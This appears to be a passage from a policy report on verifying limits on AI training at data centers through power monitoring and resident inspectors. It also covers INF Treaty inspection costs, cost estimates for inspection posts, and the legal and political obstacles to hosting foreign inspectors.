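Kimpson's perfect score is less impressive because the hidden training did not adapt to the detector, and the chip was idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours used to count false alarms. If every chip at the reference site raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the team would get about 4,500 an hour. The team would have to combine readings from many chips before reacting, which none of these experiments tested on a large cluster.

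An alarm in this system also means only that the work was undeclared. The alarm sounded almost continuously when the chip did harmless work that was missing from the first recordings. A busy cloud data center runs many different programs, and inspectors would need recordings of all of them.

Resident inspectors could help most with those first recordings. Kimpson found that an operator who corrupted them could blind the monitor without setting off any alarms, so inspectors would have to witness them. The recordings would also have to cover several days, because software trained on a single session flagged 29 percent of the same permitted work on other days. Later, inspectors could occasionally run a known training job to check that the alarm still worked.

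### How much computing a power reading can rule out

Some proposals would use power to measure the amount of computing instead of the type. The basic relation is simple:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead.

A power meter can give the same reading for very different amounts of work because the energy per operation varies. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured a 25-fold range on Nvidia A100 chips, from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation. Most of the difference came from the number format.

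In one calculation, a power reading could not rule out hidden computing equal to as much as 116 percent of what the chip could do in the same time, even if inspectors had confirmed the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work might use a faster format than declared work. In a practical test, the chip did hidden work equal to 41 percent of its capacity while its total energy use still looked consistent with the declared work.

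With more access, inspectors could lower the calculated limit to 5.9 percent. They would have to rerun the declared work on their own chips, know how fast the monitored chips were running, and make assumptions about the hidden work. No available method lets them check the speed reliably.

Even an error of 5.9 percent would be too large for the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. If the result carried over to the reference site, the meter could miss about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day, so a prohibited run could finish undetected in two days. Power readings are more useful for limits that are large compared with a site's capacity.

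### Training that consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. A model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. The attempts, called rollouts, are inference. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which rollouts took from about 70 percent to more than 90 percent of the time for each training step. In the paper's own tests, which had shorter answers, rollouts took 49 and 58 percent. *RollPacker* (2025) describes a case in which rollouts took 71 percent of the time, scoring took 7 percent and the training itself took 22 percent.

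Developers generate rollouts with the same software that serves customers, so a chip generating them would probably look like one doing permitted work. Developers can also generate rollouts and train on them at the same time on separate hardware, as *ReFlow* (2026) explains. A classifier could then correctly report inference in most of the halls while all of them were contributing to one training run. The agreement would have to specify whether rollouts count toward the training limit, especially for further training of existing models, for which the MIRI draft sets a lower limit.

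Inspectors might still find clues in the traffic. Rollouts stay inside the building while customers' answers leave it, but this would be weak evidence because a company's own AI agents also produce a lot of text that never leaves. Frequent transfers of weights are a better sign, because the chips generating rollouts need the new weights after every update or every few updates, while ordinary inference can use the same weights for weeks. For a model with a trillion one-byte weights, each transfer sends a terabyte to every group of chips that holds a copy.

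### Three claims a resident team might check

The easiest claim to confirm is that the chips are still in the data center. Resident inspectors can open a randomly chosen rack and compare the serial numbers with their list, while seals and cameras cover the racks they do not open. The host might use an empty casing with the right serial number, so inspectors should also ask to see some of the chips perform a timed calculation. Visiting inspectors with reliable seals and cameras could do most of this too. The main advantage of a resident team is that it can investigate a broken seal or a failed camera before any removed chips have done much computing elsewhere.

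Inspectors can also check directly that chips are switched off. They can open the circuit breakers, lock and seal them, and confirm that the meters read zero and the racks are cold. An idle chip should not count as off, because it can start work in a moment. Power readings help inspectors tell the difference, since an idle H100 still draws about 100 watts. Even the 129 chips that could complete a prohibited run in 90 days would draw about 90 kilowatts at full power, which is easy to see on a switchboard that should be carrying nothing. Inspectors would also have to look for batteries and generators behind the meter.

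Having an inspector on site helps much less with checking the claim that the running chips are not training. A rack that is training a model looks and sounds the same from the aisle as one that is answering questions. The host may also have good reasons to run the site at full power all day. A resident inspector might notice that a hall has become busier or that the staff are avoiding a question, but neither is good evidence of a prohibited run.

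For that claim, the team needs technical help, such as fast power meters, probes on the chips, taps on the internal network or access to the operator's records of its computing jobs. Residents could protect the instruments from tampering and investigate alarms quickly. But nobody knows how well the instruments would work at a large site if the state wanted to deceive the inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between small groups of chips, which would avoid part of this problem. If the operator removed the fast cables, the team could seal the empty sockets and check daily, by eye, that the cables were still missing. However, the limits would rule out permitted work that needs more chips than one group contains, and they would become less effective as developers found ways to train with less communication.

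## What a resident post costs

In 1990 the United States was working on five arms agreements that allowed on-site inspections, and the senior minority member of the Senate Budget Committee asked what they would cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) used the two-year-old INF Treaty as its example. It relied largely on interviews with officials and gave ranges instead of single figures. It tried to estimate what a private firm would charge to do all the work, including the time of soldiers and aircraft the government already had, so the additions to the federal budget may have been smaller.

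U.S. consumer prices have risen to about 2.6 times their 1990 level. The consumer price index averaged 130.7 in 1990, according to the Michigan Senate Fiscal Agency's *U.S. Consumer Price Index*, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) put it at 337.511 in October. The last column of the table multiplies the 1990 figures by 2.58, the ratio of the two index values.

| US spending under the INF Treaty | Millions of 1990 dollars | Millions of October 2026 dollars |
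|---|---|---|
| Establishing the post at Magna, as host | 105–110 | 271–284 |
| Establishing the post at Votkinsk, as inspector | 45–50 | 116–129 |
| Running Magna for a year | 20–30 | 52–77 |
| Running Votkinsk for a year | 10–20 | 26–52 |
| A year of Soviet visits to US bases | 1–10 | 3–26 |
| A year of US visits to Soviet bases | 1–2 | 3–5 |

### Why hosting cost more than inspecting

The United States paid more to receive Soviet inspectors at Magna, Utah, than to keep its own in Russia. Most of the setup cost at Magna was for communications security. The government reportedly spent about $100 million improving it in the surrounding area to stop the Soviets from picking up information unrelated to the treaty. Without that, setting up the post would have cost $5 million to $10 million. The inspectors' apartment complex cost $1.6 million.

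The main expense at Votkinsk was the CargoScan X-ray machine, which cost roughly $40 million, including research and development. The Congressional Budget Office lists research separately, so part of that sum may be in addition to the $45–50 million for the post. The Soviets saved money by flying many of their inspectors on Aeroflot, the Soviet commercial airline, although this took away some of the surprise of short-notice visits.

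The annual difference came mainly from staff. Each site had about 15 staff rotations a year, lasting around three weeks each. For a rotation at Votkinsk, the analysts counted 30 Americans at $600,000 to $700,000, plus up to $80,000 for flights. For a Soviet rotation at Magna, they counted 50 to 60 Americans at $750,000 to $1.25 million, plus up to $160,000 for transport. Besides escorts, the host needed interpreters at all times and security staff to protect the inspectors and watch them for spying.

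Krass (1996), in *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control*, reports that for short-notice visits too, hosting generally cost more than inspecting, because hosts assumed that most foreign inspectors were trained intelligence staff and prepared each site accordingly. An AI company would probably make the same assumption. It would also have a harder job than the government had at Magna, because the inspectors would want to enter the building that held the secrets.

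### What the auditors found

Krass compares the Congressional Budget Office's estimate with a much lower one from GAO's 1991 study of the treaty's costs. GAO put the average cost of both posts together at $12.4 million a year in 1989 dollars (about $34 million in today's money), while the Congressional Budget Office had estimated $30 million to $50 million in 1990 dollars (about $77 million to $129 million today).

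Krass concludes that the early estimates were much too high. This may be right, since other inspections also turned out cheaper than expected, though chemical weapons inspections were apparently an exception. But the two studies counted different costs. GAO counted only what it could attribute directly to the Army, the Air Force and the On-Site Inspection Agency. It found many other costs that nobody had recorded separately, such as FBI counterintelligence, staff borrowed from other agencies, and help from American embassies.

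Krass thinks overhead of this kind typically adds a few percent. Military salaries were a larger omission, because the inspection agency did not count its soldiers as a cost. A former director said in 1995 that the soldiers were worth about $30 million a year, when the agency's official budget was under $100 million.

GAO also found that the agency had to hire staff four to six months before a treaty took effect. Legislators may not want to fund that hiring before they have approved the treaty, and the Congressional Budget Office expected agencies to cover some early costs from funds meant for other purposes. The MIRI draft allows 120 days for consolidating chips. For inspectors to be ready by the end of that period, recruiting would have to start at about the time the agreement took effect, or earlier.

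### A year of residence or a year of visits

At first, the INF Treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice visits a year. By the Congressional Budget Office's figures, the post at Votkinsk cost about ten times as much as all the American visits to Soviet bases. GAO's figures give a similar ratio. A visit cost about $60,000, so 20 visits cost $1.2 million, compared with $12.4 million for the posts. The $12.4 million also includes hosting the Soviets at Magna, however.

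An inspector-day cost only somewhat more at a resident post than on a visit. Thirty people at Votkinsk provided about 11,000 inspector-days a year. A visit took ten people about a week, including travel and briefings, so 20 visits used about 1,400 inspector-days. Dividing the annual costs by these numbers gives $900 to $1,800 a day at Votkinsk and $700 to $1,400 a day for visits. The post's annual cost was higher mainly because it provided about eight times as many inspector-days.

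It is not clear that anyone needed that much time. Krass thought the treaty was clearly worth its costs, except perhaps those of the two posts.

The expense may have discouraged negotiators from planning more resident posts. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office expected START to lead to four or five posts in each country. Hosting the Soviet teams would have cost the United States $55 million to $135 million a year, and running the American ones $25 million to $75 million. American short-notice visits to Soviet bases would have cost only $2 million to $5 million.

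Preparing the American plants would have cost another $60 million to $350 million. The range was wide partly because several of the plants might be near sensitive communications facilities, as the plant at Magna was.

Krass reports that the number of proposed sites fell from five in the first American draft to one in the final treaty, and that cost was an important reason. The final treaty allowed the Americans two posts, however, and Krass is also wrong that both sides had already dropped the one he counts. Cost is still a plausible reason, since the posts would have been the treaty's largest recurring expense.

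### An example for one data center

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast, for the reference site, which has a capital cost of $3.3 billion. Most of the inputs are round numbers chosen for the example.

Keeping one position filled around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. A person who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks provides 1,760 hours, so each position needs about five people.

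| Job | On duty at once | People employed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the gate and deliveries | 2, day and night | 10 |
| Watching instruments and answering alarms | 1, day and night | 5 |
| Walking the halls to check seals and cameras | 2, day and night | 10 |
| Leading the team, interpreting and examining chips | 4, on weekdays | 5 |
| Total | 5 at night, 9 on weekdays | 30 |

The inspectors at the gate and in the halls work in pairs, as inspectors did at Votkinsk. Three of the five weekday staff are specialists in chips and networks. The host employs 55 escorts, interpreters and guards, which is the middle of the range for Magna.

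| Item | Assumption | Millions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 27 at $250,000 each | 6.75 |
| Chip and network specialists | 3 at $1 million each | 3.00 |
| Inspectors' equipment | $25 million, replaced every five years | 5.00 |
| Host's escorts, interpreters and guards | 55 at $150,000 each | 8.25 |
| Host's security and building work | $50 million, spread over ten years | 5.00 |
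| Lost operating time | 1% of the year | 6.60 |
| Total | | 34.60 |

The $250,000 for an ordinary inspector has to cover pay, benefits, housing, travel and some headquarters support. It may be too low. In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office allowed $500 a day for a contractor, which is about $1,300 today, or $336,000 for 260 working days. The specialists' $1 million is within the range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior engineers at leading AI companies.

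Each hour of complete shutdown wastes about $75,000 of capital, because the chips lose value whether or not they run. This figure comes from spreading $3.3 billion over five years, or $660 million a year.

The total is close to GAO's figure for the INF posts in today's money, and less than half of the Congressional Budget Office's lowest estimate. Those figures cover inspecting at one site and hosting inspectors at another, so the comparison is loose. It still suggests that $35 million is a reasonable order of magnitude but could easily be too low.

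The inspecting party would pay $14.75 million of the total. An INF-style visit costs $160,000 in today's prices, so the same money would cover about 90 visits a year, or one every four days. If the visits came at random and the inspectors recognized any run in progress, they would catch about 95 percent of 11.6-day runs on 1,000 chips, but only about 3 percent of the faster runs that used the whole site. Visits are therefore a reasonable use of the money if the main worry is a slow run on a small part of the site, but not if it is a fast one.

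### Ten, fifty and two hundred posts

The next table multiplies the example's figures by the number of sites, assuming each is the size of the reference site. Costs are in millions of dollars a year.

| Posts | Inspectors | Inspecting party pays | Hosts pay | Total | Capital cost of the sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 147.5 | 198.5 | 346 | $33 billion |
| 50 | 1,500 | 737.5 | 992.5 | 1,730 | $165 billion |
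| 200 | 6,000 | 2,950 | 3,970 | 6,920 | $660 billion |

The annual cost is about 1 percent of what the sites cost to build, or 5 percent over five years, so companies that can afford such sites could afford the posts. The host's share is larger than the inspecting party's because the example follows the INF pattern, in which each country paid its own inspectors and the host paid for escorts and building work. Other arrangements are possible. For on-site measurement of nuclear tests, the Congressional Budget Office expected the inspecting party to pay for almost everything except building lodging.

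The same sums would be very large relative to an international inspectorate's budget. The IAEA's safeguards budget for 2026 is about €172 million, made up of €146 million and $26 million, which the agency converts at one dollar to the euro. At that rate, the inspecting party's share for ten posts would equal 86 percent of the budget. For 50 posts it would be more than four times the budget, and for 200 posts 17 times. A stronger euro would lower these ratios somewhat.

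The IAEA spends much less per site because it relies mostly on visits and instruments. Krass reports that it had 524 nuclear facilities under safeguards at the end of 1994 and a safeguards budget of about $70 million, or roughly $130,000 per facility. He also reports that its inspectors worked 11,000 person-days in 1990. That is about as many days as the 30 Americans spent at Votkinsk in a year, though the IAEA counts only days of inspection.

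A resident post also needs funding that arrives on time. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* puts the agency's whole regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, with no nominal increase. The European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) records that in June more than half of the agency's member states had not paid their contributions, and that its head warned it could cover operations only until mid-August. An inspectorate short of money can postpone a visit, but if a resident team goes home for two months, hundreds of prohibited runs could take place at the reference site.

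A flat budget also does damage, though more slowly. The IAEA's safeguards budget hardly grew in real terms from 1984 to the mid-1990s, while the number of facilities kept rising. According to Krass, the share of facilities where the agency fully met its inspection goals fell from 83 to 68 percent between 1990 and 1994. AI data centers are growing much faster than nuclear power did in those years, so a fixed budget would become inadequate sooner.

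Governments also could not count on savings elsewhere to offset the cost. The Congressional Budget Office expected the five agreements of 1990 to save about $9.2 billion a year, far more than they cost to verify, because the United States would have smaller forces to maintain. Companies own most large AI sites, so limiting what the chips do would not cut public spending in the same way.

### What changes the total most

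The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the others fixed. Totals are for one post, in millions of dollars a year. The total in the example is 34.6.

| Assumption | Low case | Total | High case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 15 inspectors, half the host staff | 25.6 | 60 inspectors, twice the host staff | 52.6 |
| Expert pay | $250,000 for every inspector | 32.4 | $1 million for every inspector | 54.9 |
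| Equipment | $5 million every five years | 30.6 | $100 million every five years | 49.6 |
| Host security | $10 million over ten years | 30.6 | $258 million over ten years | 55.4 |
| Lost operating time | None | 28.0 | 5% of the year | 61.0 |

A post would cost about $10 million a year if every low case held, and about $155 million if every high case did. At the high figure, 200 posts would cost $31 billion a year.

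A larger team raises costs for both the inspectorate and the host, because more inspectors need more escorts. One extra position, filled day and night, would add about $2.6 million a year.

Expert pay could be the hardest cost to control. Thirty engineers paid $1 million each would cost more than three times as much as the mixed team in the example. Few posts would need 30 engineers, since checking seals and deliveries does not require an AI engineer. But even with three specialists per post, 200 posts would need 600 specialists. They would need 6,000 inspectors in total, more than 20 times as many as the IAEA had in 2021.

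The high figure for equipment is roughly what CargoScan cost in today's money. Much of the cost of a new instrument is development, which the parties pay for only once, so if 50 posts shared a $100 million program, each post's share would be $2 million. The parties would still need to check that the instrument was worth having. In the 1990s the United States planned to measure large Soviet nuclear tests with cables buried beside the bomb. The Congressional Budget Office expected this to cost $50 million to $100 million a year. Krass calls the plan "verification overkill", because distant seismic stations were nearly as accurate and the extra precision would not have made cheating much harder.

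The high figure for host security is the Magna cost in today's dollars. A data center might spend less, or much more if the host rebuilt its network to keep inspectors away from its models. How much of that cost to attribute to the inspections is debatable, since a company with valuable models has reason to protect them from thieves anyway. The Congressional Budget Office faced a similar question with chemical weapons, and left out the cost of destroying them because Congress had already ordered their destruction for other reasons.

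The cost of lost operating time has the widest range in the table and grows with the size of the site. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $100,000 to $5 million for disruption at an inspected factory, including compensation to private owners for lost output. At the reference site, a 1 percent loss of operating time is 88 hours of shutdown a year. The Abilene campus cost $31.2 billion, so the same loss there would waste about $62 million of capital a year, more than twice the total of all the other items in the example.

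Inspectors could avoid much of this loss by installing their meters during planned maintenance and opening racks only when technicians were already working on them. A rule that stopped the chips whenever the inspectors were absent would be riskier, because one day's shutdown at the reference site would waste $1.8 million, about as much as the whole team earns in two months.

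## Whether host states and companies would accept resident inspectors

For most of the Cold War, Soviet leaders treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying. In 1987 they agreed to let 30 Americans live outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, and the United States had to decide how many Soviet inspectors it would accept in return. The negotiating record shows what changed and what conditions each government wanted. It is less useful for judging whether private companies, which own most large AI sites, would accept inspectors.

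### How Moscow changed its mind

The Soviet Union and the United States at first disagreed about on-site inspection. In March 1928 the Soviet Union proposed a partial disarmament treaty with on-site inspections and "permanent working control" at arms factories, but most Western governments rejected it. Kokeyev and Androsov (1990), two Soviet Foreign Ministry officials, write in *Verification* that the US government had already told its delegates it would not tolerate inspection by foreign bodies.

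After the Second World War the positions switched. The United States had far more nuclear weapons, and Soviet leaders feared that inspectors would collect intelligence while nobody disarmed. In 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's "open skies" proposal, which would have let the two countries photograph each other's territory from the air, arguing that the pictures would help American forces aim a disarming first strike.

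The Soviet Union did not refuse all inspections. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required inspections.

Kokeyev and Androsov think Soviet caution made sense while the country was weaker than the United States, but not after it reached nuclear parity around 1970. Parity alone did not change the policy, which lasted until Mikhail Gorbachev took power 15 years later. According to *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns and colleagues, 2012), he doubted that the struggling Soviet economy could support so much military spending, and he wanted better relations abroad while he carried out reforms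 at home.

In April 1987 Gorbachev offered Secretary of State George Shultz deeper verification than the United States was prepared for, according to a National Security Archive guide to declassified documents (2019). But the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) describes his negotiators as reluctant to discuss details in December 1986, and they began to reveal their own verification position only in June 1987. The decision to accept inspectors was thus political, and the details came later.

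China could reason as the Soviet Union did in 1955. It has much less AI computing capacity than the United States, and inspectors would show the United States how far behind it is. The leading country may also refuse because, as Daley points out, it has little incentive to accept monitoring if a large lead in AI brings a lasting advantage.

### Washington considers Soviet inspectors at home

On March 12, 1987, the United States proposed continuous monitoring of declared missile facilities and short-notice inspections of suspect sites. American officials said privately that this meant stationing 200 Soviets at 6 to 14 U.S. facilities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987). Shultz admitted that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter."

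Senator Pete Wilson, a former mayor of San Diego, which had many defense plants, expected "one hellish problem". Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, was less worried. He argued that because the United States was the more open society, it had more to learn from access to Soviet plants than the Soviets had from access to American ones. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment questioned whether the benefits of a permanent Soviet presence would outweigh the risk of espionage.

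Some Reagan administration officials apparently counted on the Soviets to refuse. According to a recollection in The Foreign Service Journal (2012), they wanted no agreement and argued for "anywhere, anytime" inspections because the demand was unrealistic.

In July Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all the missiles under discussion, and the United States, which had demanded on-site inspection for decades, reconsidered how much of it to require. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency records that Washington weighed the benefits of inspecting suspect sites against giving Soviet inspectors access to sensitive facilities and private property, and settled for less than it had demanded. According to Kokeyev and Androsov, the American draft treaty would also have restricted inspectors at the monitored plants to the perimeter and the exits. Soviet delegates objected that this would weaken verification.

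The treaty almost left out permanent posts. Once both sides had agreed to stop producing the missiles, the United States no longer thought it essential to monitor the factories. In October, the Soviets disclosed that the first stages of the SS-20 and the SS-25 looked alike, and offered the post at Votkinsk. In return, the United States opened the plant at Magna to the Soviets. It had considered admitting 200 Soviets to as many as 14 sites, but ended up admitting no more than 30 to a single site.

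### The conditions both sides accepted

The table lists the main conditions that made the two posts tolerable and considers whether they could work at data centers.

| Condition | At Votkinsk and Magna | At AI data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rights | One plant and up to 30 inspectors each | The same rules would put many more posts in the United States than in China |
| No entry | Inspectors stayed at the gate and the fence | Possible, but inspectors could not see what the chips were doing |
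| Escorts | Host officials attended measurements and outings | Possible, though the halls would need escorts day and night |
| Limited instruments | The host examined the equipment, and the X-ray showed only two strips of the missile | Possible if an instrument can report only the agreed quantity |
| End date | Inspection rights ran out after 13 years | Possible, perhaps with shorter terms because the chips change quickly |

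The United States and the Soviet Union had equal inspection rights, but the Soviet side was open to more inspections. Kokeyev and Androsov cite press estimates that over 13 years the United States could carry out about 400 inspections in the Soviet Union and its allies, and the Soviets about 240 in the West, because the Soviet side had more sites. The Soviet government accepted this five-to-three ratio.

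Monitoring data centers would burden the United States more than China. If the threshold were 100,000 H100-equivalents, the United States would host perhaps two dozen posts and China none. American companies could then complain that the arrangement was one-sided, as Russia did before the last monitors left Votkinsk in 2009, though that imbalance was much smaller. The parties could agree on an equal number of posts, but then most of the large American sites would have none. A lower threshold would bring in more Chinese sites, but also more American ones.

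Inspecting data centers in other countries would also require those countries' consent. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that inspections of missile sites in allied countries required those countries' consent, although only the two superpowers had signed the treaty. The superpowers made separate agreements with seven European states. Similarly, neither an American company with a data center in Malaysia nor the US government could admit Chinese inspectors there without Malaysia's consent.

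### What the host of a data center could lose

The Votkinsk inspectors never saw the assembly line, and the Magna plant had stopped making the banned motors before the Soviets arrived. Inspectors at a data center, however, would want to learn about ongoing work that the owner considers its most valuable secret.

Host states and companies probably fear theft of model weights most. An inspector could not copy a model by looking at a rack, but might do so by attaching a device to the network or bribing a technician. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reported that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Security may have improved since, but a company that can't protect its models from its own staff has good reason to keep a rival state's inspectors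 away from them.

Inspectors could also learn a lot without stealing anything. Daley lists what they might ask for to check the size of a training run: chip inventories, network traffic, how the chips connect and how busy they are. This information would also show how a company organizes its training and how quickly a country could mobilize its computing power. Even a series of brief compliance reports might reveal the timing of a company's experiments to someone who compared them with satellite images and job advertisements. The inspecting party could store the data and analyze it years later with better AI.

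Some of the information at a data center belongs to customers, who would have had no part in the agreement. A cloud provider's chips may be handling a hospital's records or a foreign bank's accounts. Cameras and power meters would reveal little about this data, but taps on the internal network could reveal much more, and contracts or privacy laws might forbid the operator to allow such taps.

Military work is harder to protect because one cluster may serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. A government could move its secret work to separate buildings, but someone would then have to verify what those buildings were used for.

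Sabotage is another worry, because someone who walks the halls every day learns which pumps, switchboards and cables the site depends on. The Soviet Union raised a similar objection to aerial photography in 1955, that knowledge gathered for verification could help an enemy choose targets. An inspector's instrument could also contain hidden components. The host could examine it before use, as under the INF Treaty. For small electronics, the inspectors could bring several identical devices and let the host take some apart before choosing which one to install.

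### Private owners and the Fourth Amendment

In the United States, a company might be able to refuse inspectors even if the government had signed the agreement. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that federal workplace inspectors needed a warrant if the owner refused to let them in. A treaty does not remove this protection, because the Constitution ranks above treaties.

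Congress can authorize inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. By 2015 the Supreme Court had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car junkyards. Congress could pass a detailed law on AI data centers and argue that they belong on the list, but the companies would probably contest this.

The Chemical Weapons Convention raised the same problem, because it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. Under the 1998 U.S. law that implements the convention, the government first asks for the owner's consent. If the owner refuses, a routine inspection requires an administrative warrant, which a judge can issue without evidence of a crime, and a challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause.

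These procedures suit visits that last hours or days. A warrant normally covers a particular search, so it would be a poor basis for keeping a team on site for years. Consent would be more practical. The government could make admission of inspectors a condition of a power permit, a federal contract or a license to operate, much as nuclear plant owners accept the NRC's resident inspectors along with their licenses. The NRC's inspectors work for the American government, however, and courts have never had to decide whether an AI company must host inspectors who work for a foreign one.

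The Fifth Amendment requires the US government to pay for property it takes, which could add to the cost of resident inspection. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter* (1982), the Supreme Court required compensation for a small, permanent installation of cable television equipment on a roof. An inspectors' compound on company land might also require compensation, but the payment would probably be small compared with the cost of a data center.

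Private ownership caused less trouble at Magna. Hercules made rocket motors for American missiles, so it had a strong commercial reason to cooperate with the government, which also paid for most of the extra security. The largest AI companies have many customers besides the government and could afford a long court case.

### Hiding secrets from inspectors on site

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can protect its secrets through "managed access". It may cover displays, log off computers, remove sensitive papers and limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they choose at random. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concerns by other means. The convention also lets a state take account of its constitutional rules on property and searches when it grants access for a challenge inspection. These provisions answer part of the Fourth Amendment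 objection, because a judge is more likely to accept a narrow search than an unlimited one.

Both sides similarly limited what inspectors could see on INF visits. Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the American inspections, told the Los Angeles Times in *'A Changing Relationship'* that the host had "pretty much vacuumed" a base before the inspectors saw it. Normal training and maintenance stopped, and staff covered the instructions on the walls and even serial numbers. He said each side made sure the other got no "freebies".

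A missile base can stop work for a day while inspectors visit, but a data center would have to keep running throughout resident inspectors' stay, so managed access would have to be designed into the building. Inspectors could follow fixed routes past enclosed racks, and screens showing customers' work would have to face away from the aisles.

Getting hosts to accept the instruments is harder. Daley argues that instruments should separate evidence of compliance from other information, and that the host should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He calls this "filterability". The Soviets had a simple version at Votkinsk, where their radiation detectors showed whether the inspectors' X-rays had strayed outside the agreed zone. Daley considers it unproven that AI chip monitoring could do the same against a state.

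Concealment also leaves doubt, because an inspector who sees a covered screen cannot tell whether it shows a hospital's records or a prohibited run. Daley expects a vicious circle in which hosts restrict access for fear of spying, and opponents of the agreement point to the remaining doubt and demand more access, which makes the hosts more afraid.

Governments could also write different rules for different sites, as the MIRI draft does by treating military and intelligence facilities more lightly. This would remove the strongest security objection but leave an obvious place to cheat. Exempting only small military clusters would not prevent cheating, because a cluster of 32 H100-equivalents could finish a prohibited training run in about a year. Any exempt site of military value would therefore need some other form of verification.

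### What a gate team would give away

Hosts would have much less to fear from inspectors who stayed outside, as they did at Votkinsk. They could not get near the racks, so most of the threats to weights, customer data and military work would disappear. The legal problem would also be smaller, since the inspectors would mainly search vehicles and cargo.

Inspectors would still learn from deliveries which chips the owner was buying and how fast the site was growing. They would also learn from the flow of broken parts how often the hardware failed. The host might also worry about listening equipment in the inspectors' compound, as the United States did at Magna.

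Epoch AI already publishes estimates of much of this for American sites, but outsiders are much less certain about Horinger, in China. American inspectors would therefore probably learn more at a Chinese gate than Chinese inspectors would at an American one. Perle made the same argument about Soviet missile plants in 1987. This imbalance could help persuade the US Senate, but it might put Beijing off.

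Host states and companies would more readily accept a team at the gate, mainly because it could not see the computing, but for the same reason it would miss most violations. The Soviet delegates complained that perimeter monitoring would weaken verification. That objection is much more serious for data centers than it was for missiles, because a prohibited computing run can take place without anything passing through the gate.

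Negotiators could start with a gate team to keep count of the chips, then add power meters and other instruments as trust grew. But a host could accept only the gate team and still say it had accepted inspectors.

### What companies and governments accept today

AI companies have begun to accept outside auditors. On September 29, 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord gave no dates, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists deadlines that followed in December. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety team by December 31, and promised minimum internal standards for technical controls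 by January 31, 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The company hires these auditors to check its safety controls, whereas resident inspectors would count chips on behalf of a rival government. The accord also leaves out Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft, which are among the companies inspectors would most need to reach because they own the chips at three of the five largest sites.

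The accord does not suggest that the US government would force companies to admit anyone. At its launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). But Washington is considering whether to give the commitments legal force (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*). Compulsory audits would get companies used to having outsiders on site and might strengthen the legal case for American inspectors, but they would not settle whether foreign inspectors could come too.

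One company in the United Arab Emirates has accepted controls on its chips to satisfy the American government. G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi, said in February 2026 that it would tightly control the advanced American chips in its data centers, according to circuit.news' *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. American officials had long worried that China might obtain such technology through the Gulf states. G42 would run the monitoring system itself, so its promise does not amount to accepting resident American inspectors.

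The arrangement shows that access to chips is a strong incentive. Belfield proposes using this incentive more widely. Governments would let companies accumulate advanced chips only if the companies accepted oversight, which could grow to include anonymized usage reports, audits and inspections by regulators. Later, an international agency would certify national oversight systems, and countries without certification could not import the chips.

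Making chip exports conditional on accepting inspectors could work well on countries that depend on imported chips. It would put little pressure on the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the leading chips, and less and less on China as it makes more of its own. The Horinger site in China already runs on Huawei chips. The United States and China are the two countries whose consent matters most, and they would need another reason to agree, such as fear of what the other might build.

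The United States and China have at least started talking about AI safety. Their leaders agreed on a new round of talks at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. In September, U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. He said he wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The proposal left out controls on chip exports, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

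China and the United States agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI, meet again in November and set up a communication channel, according to a Reuters report summarized in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). An alert system relies on each government to report its own incidents, so nobody has to enter a foreign data center. Agreeing to one is therefore little evidence of whether either government would admit inspectors.

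China accepts foreign inspectors in other fields. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it opens its chemical plants to inspectors from an international body, but those inspectors come for short visits and do not answer to the US government.

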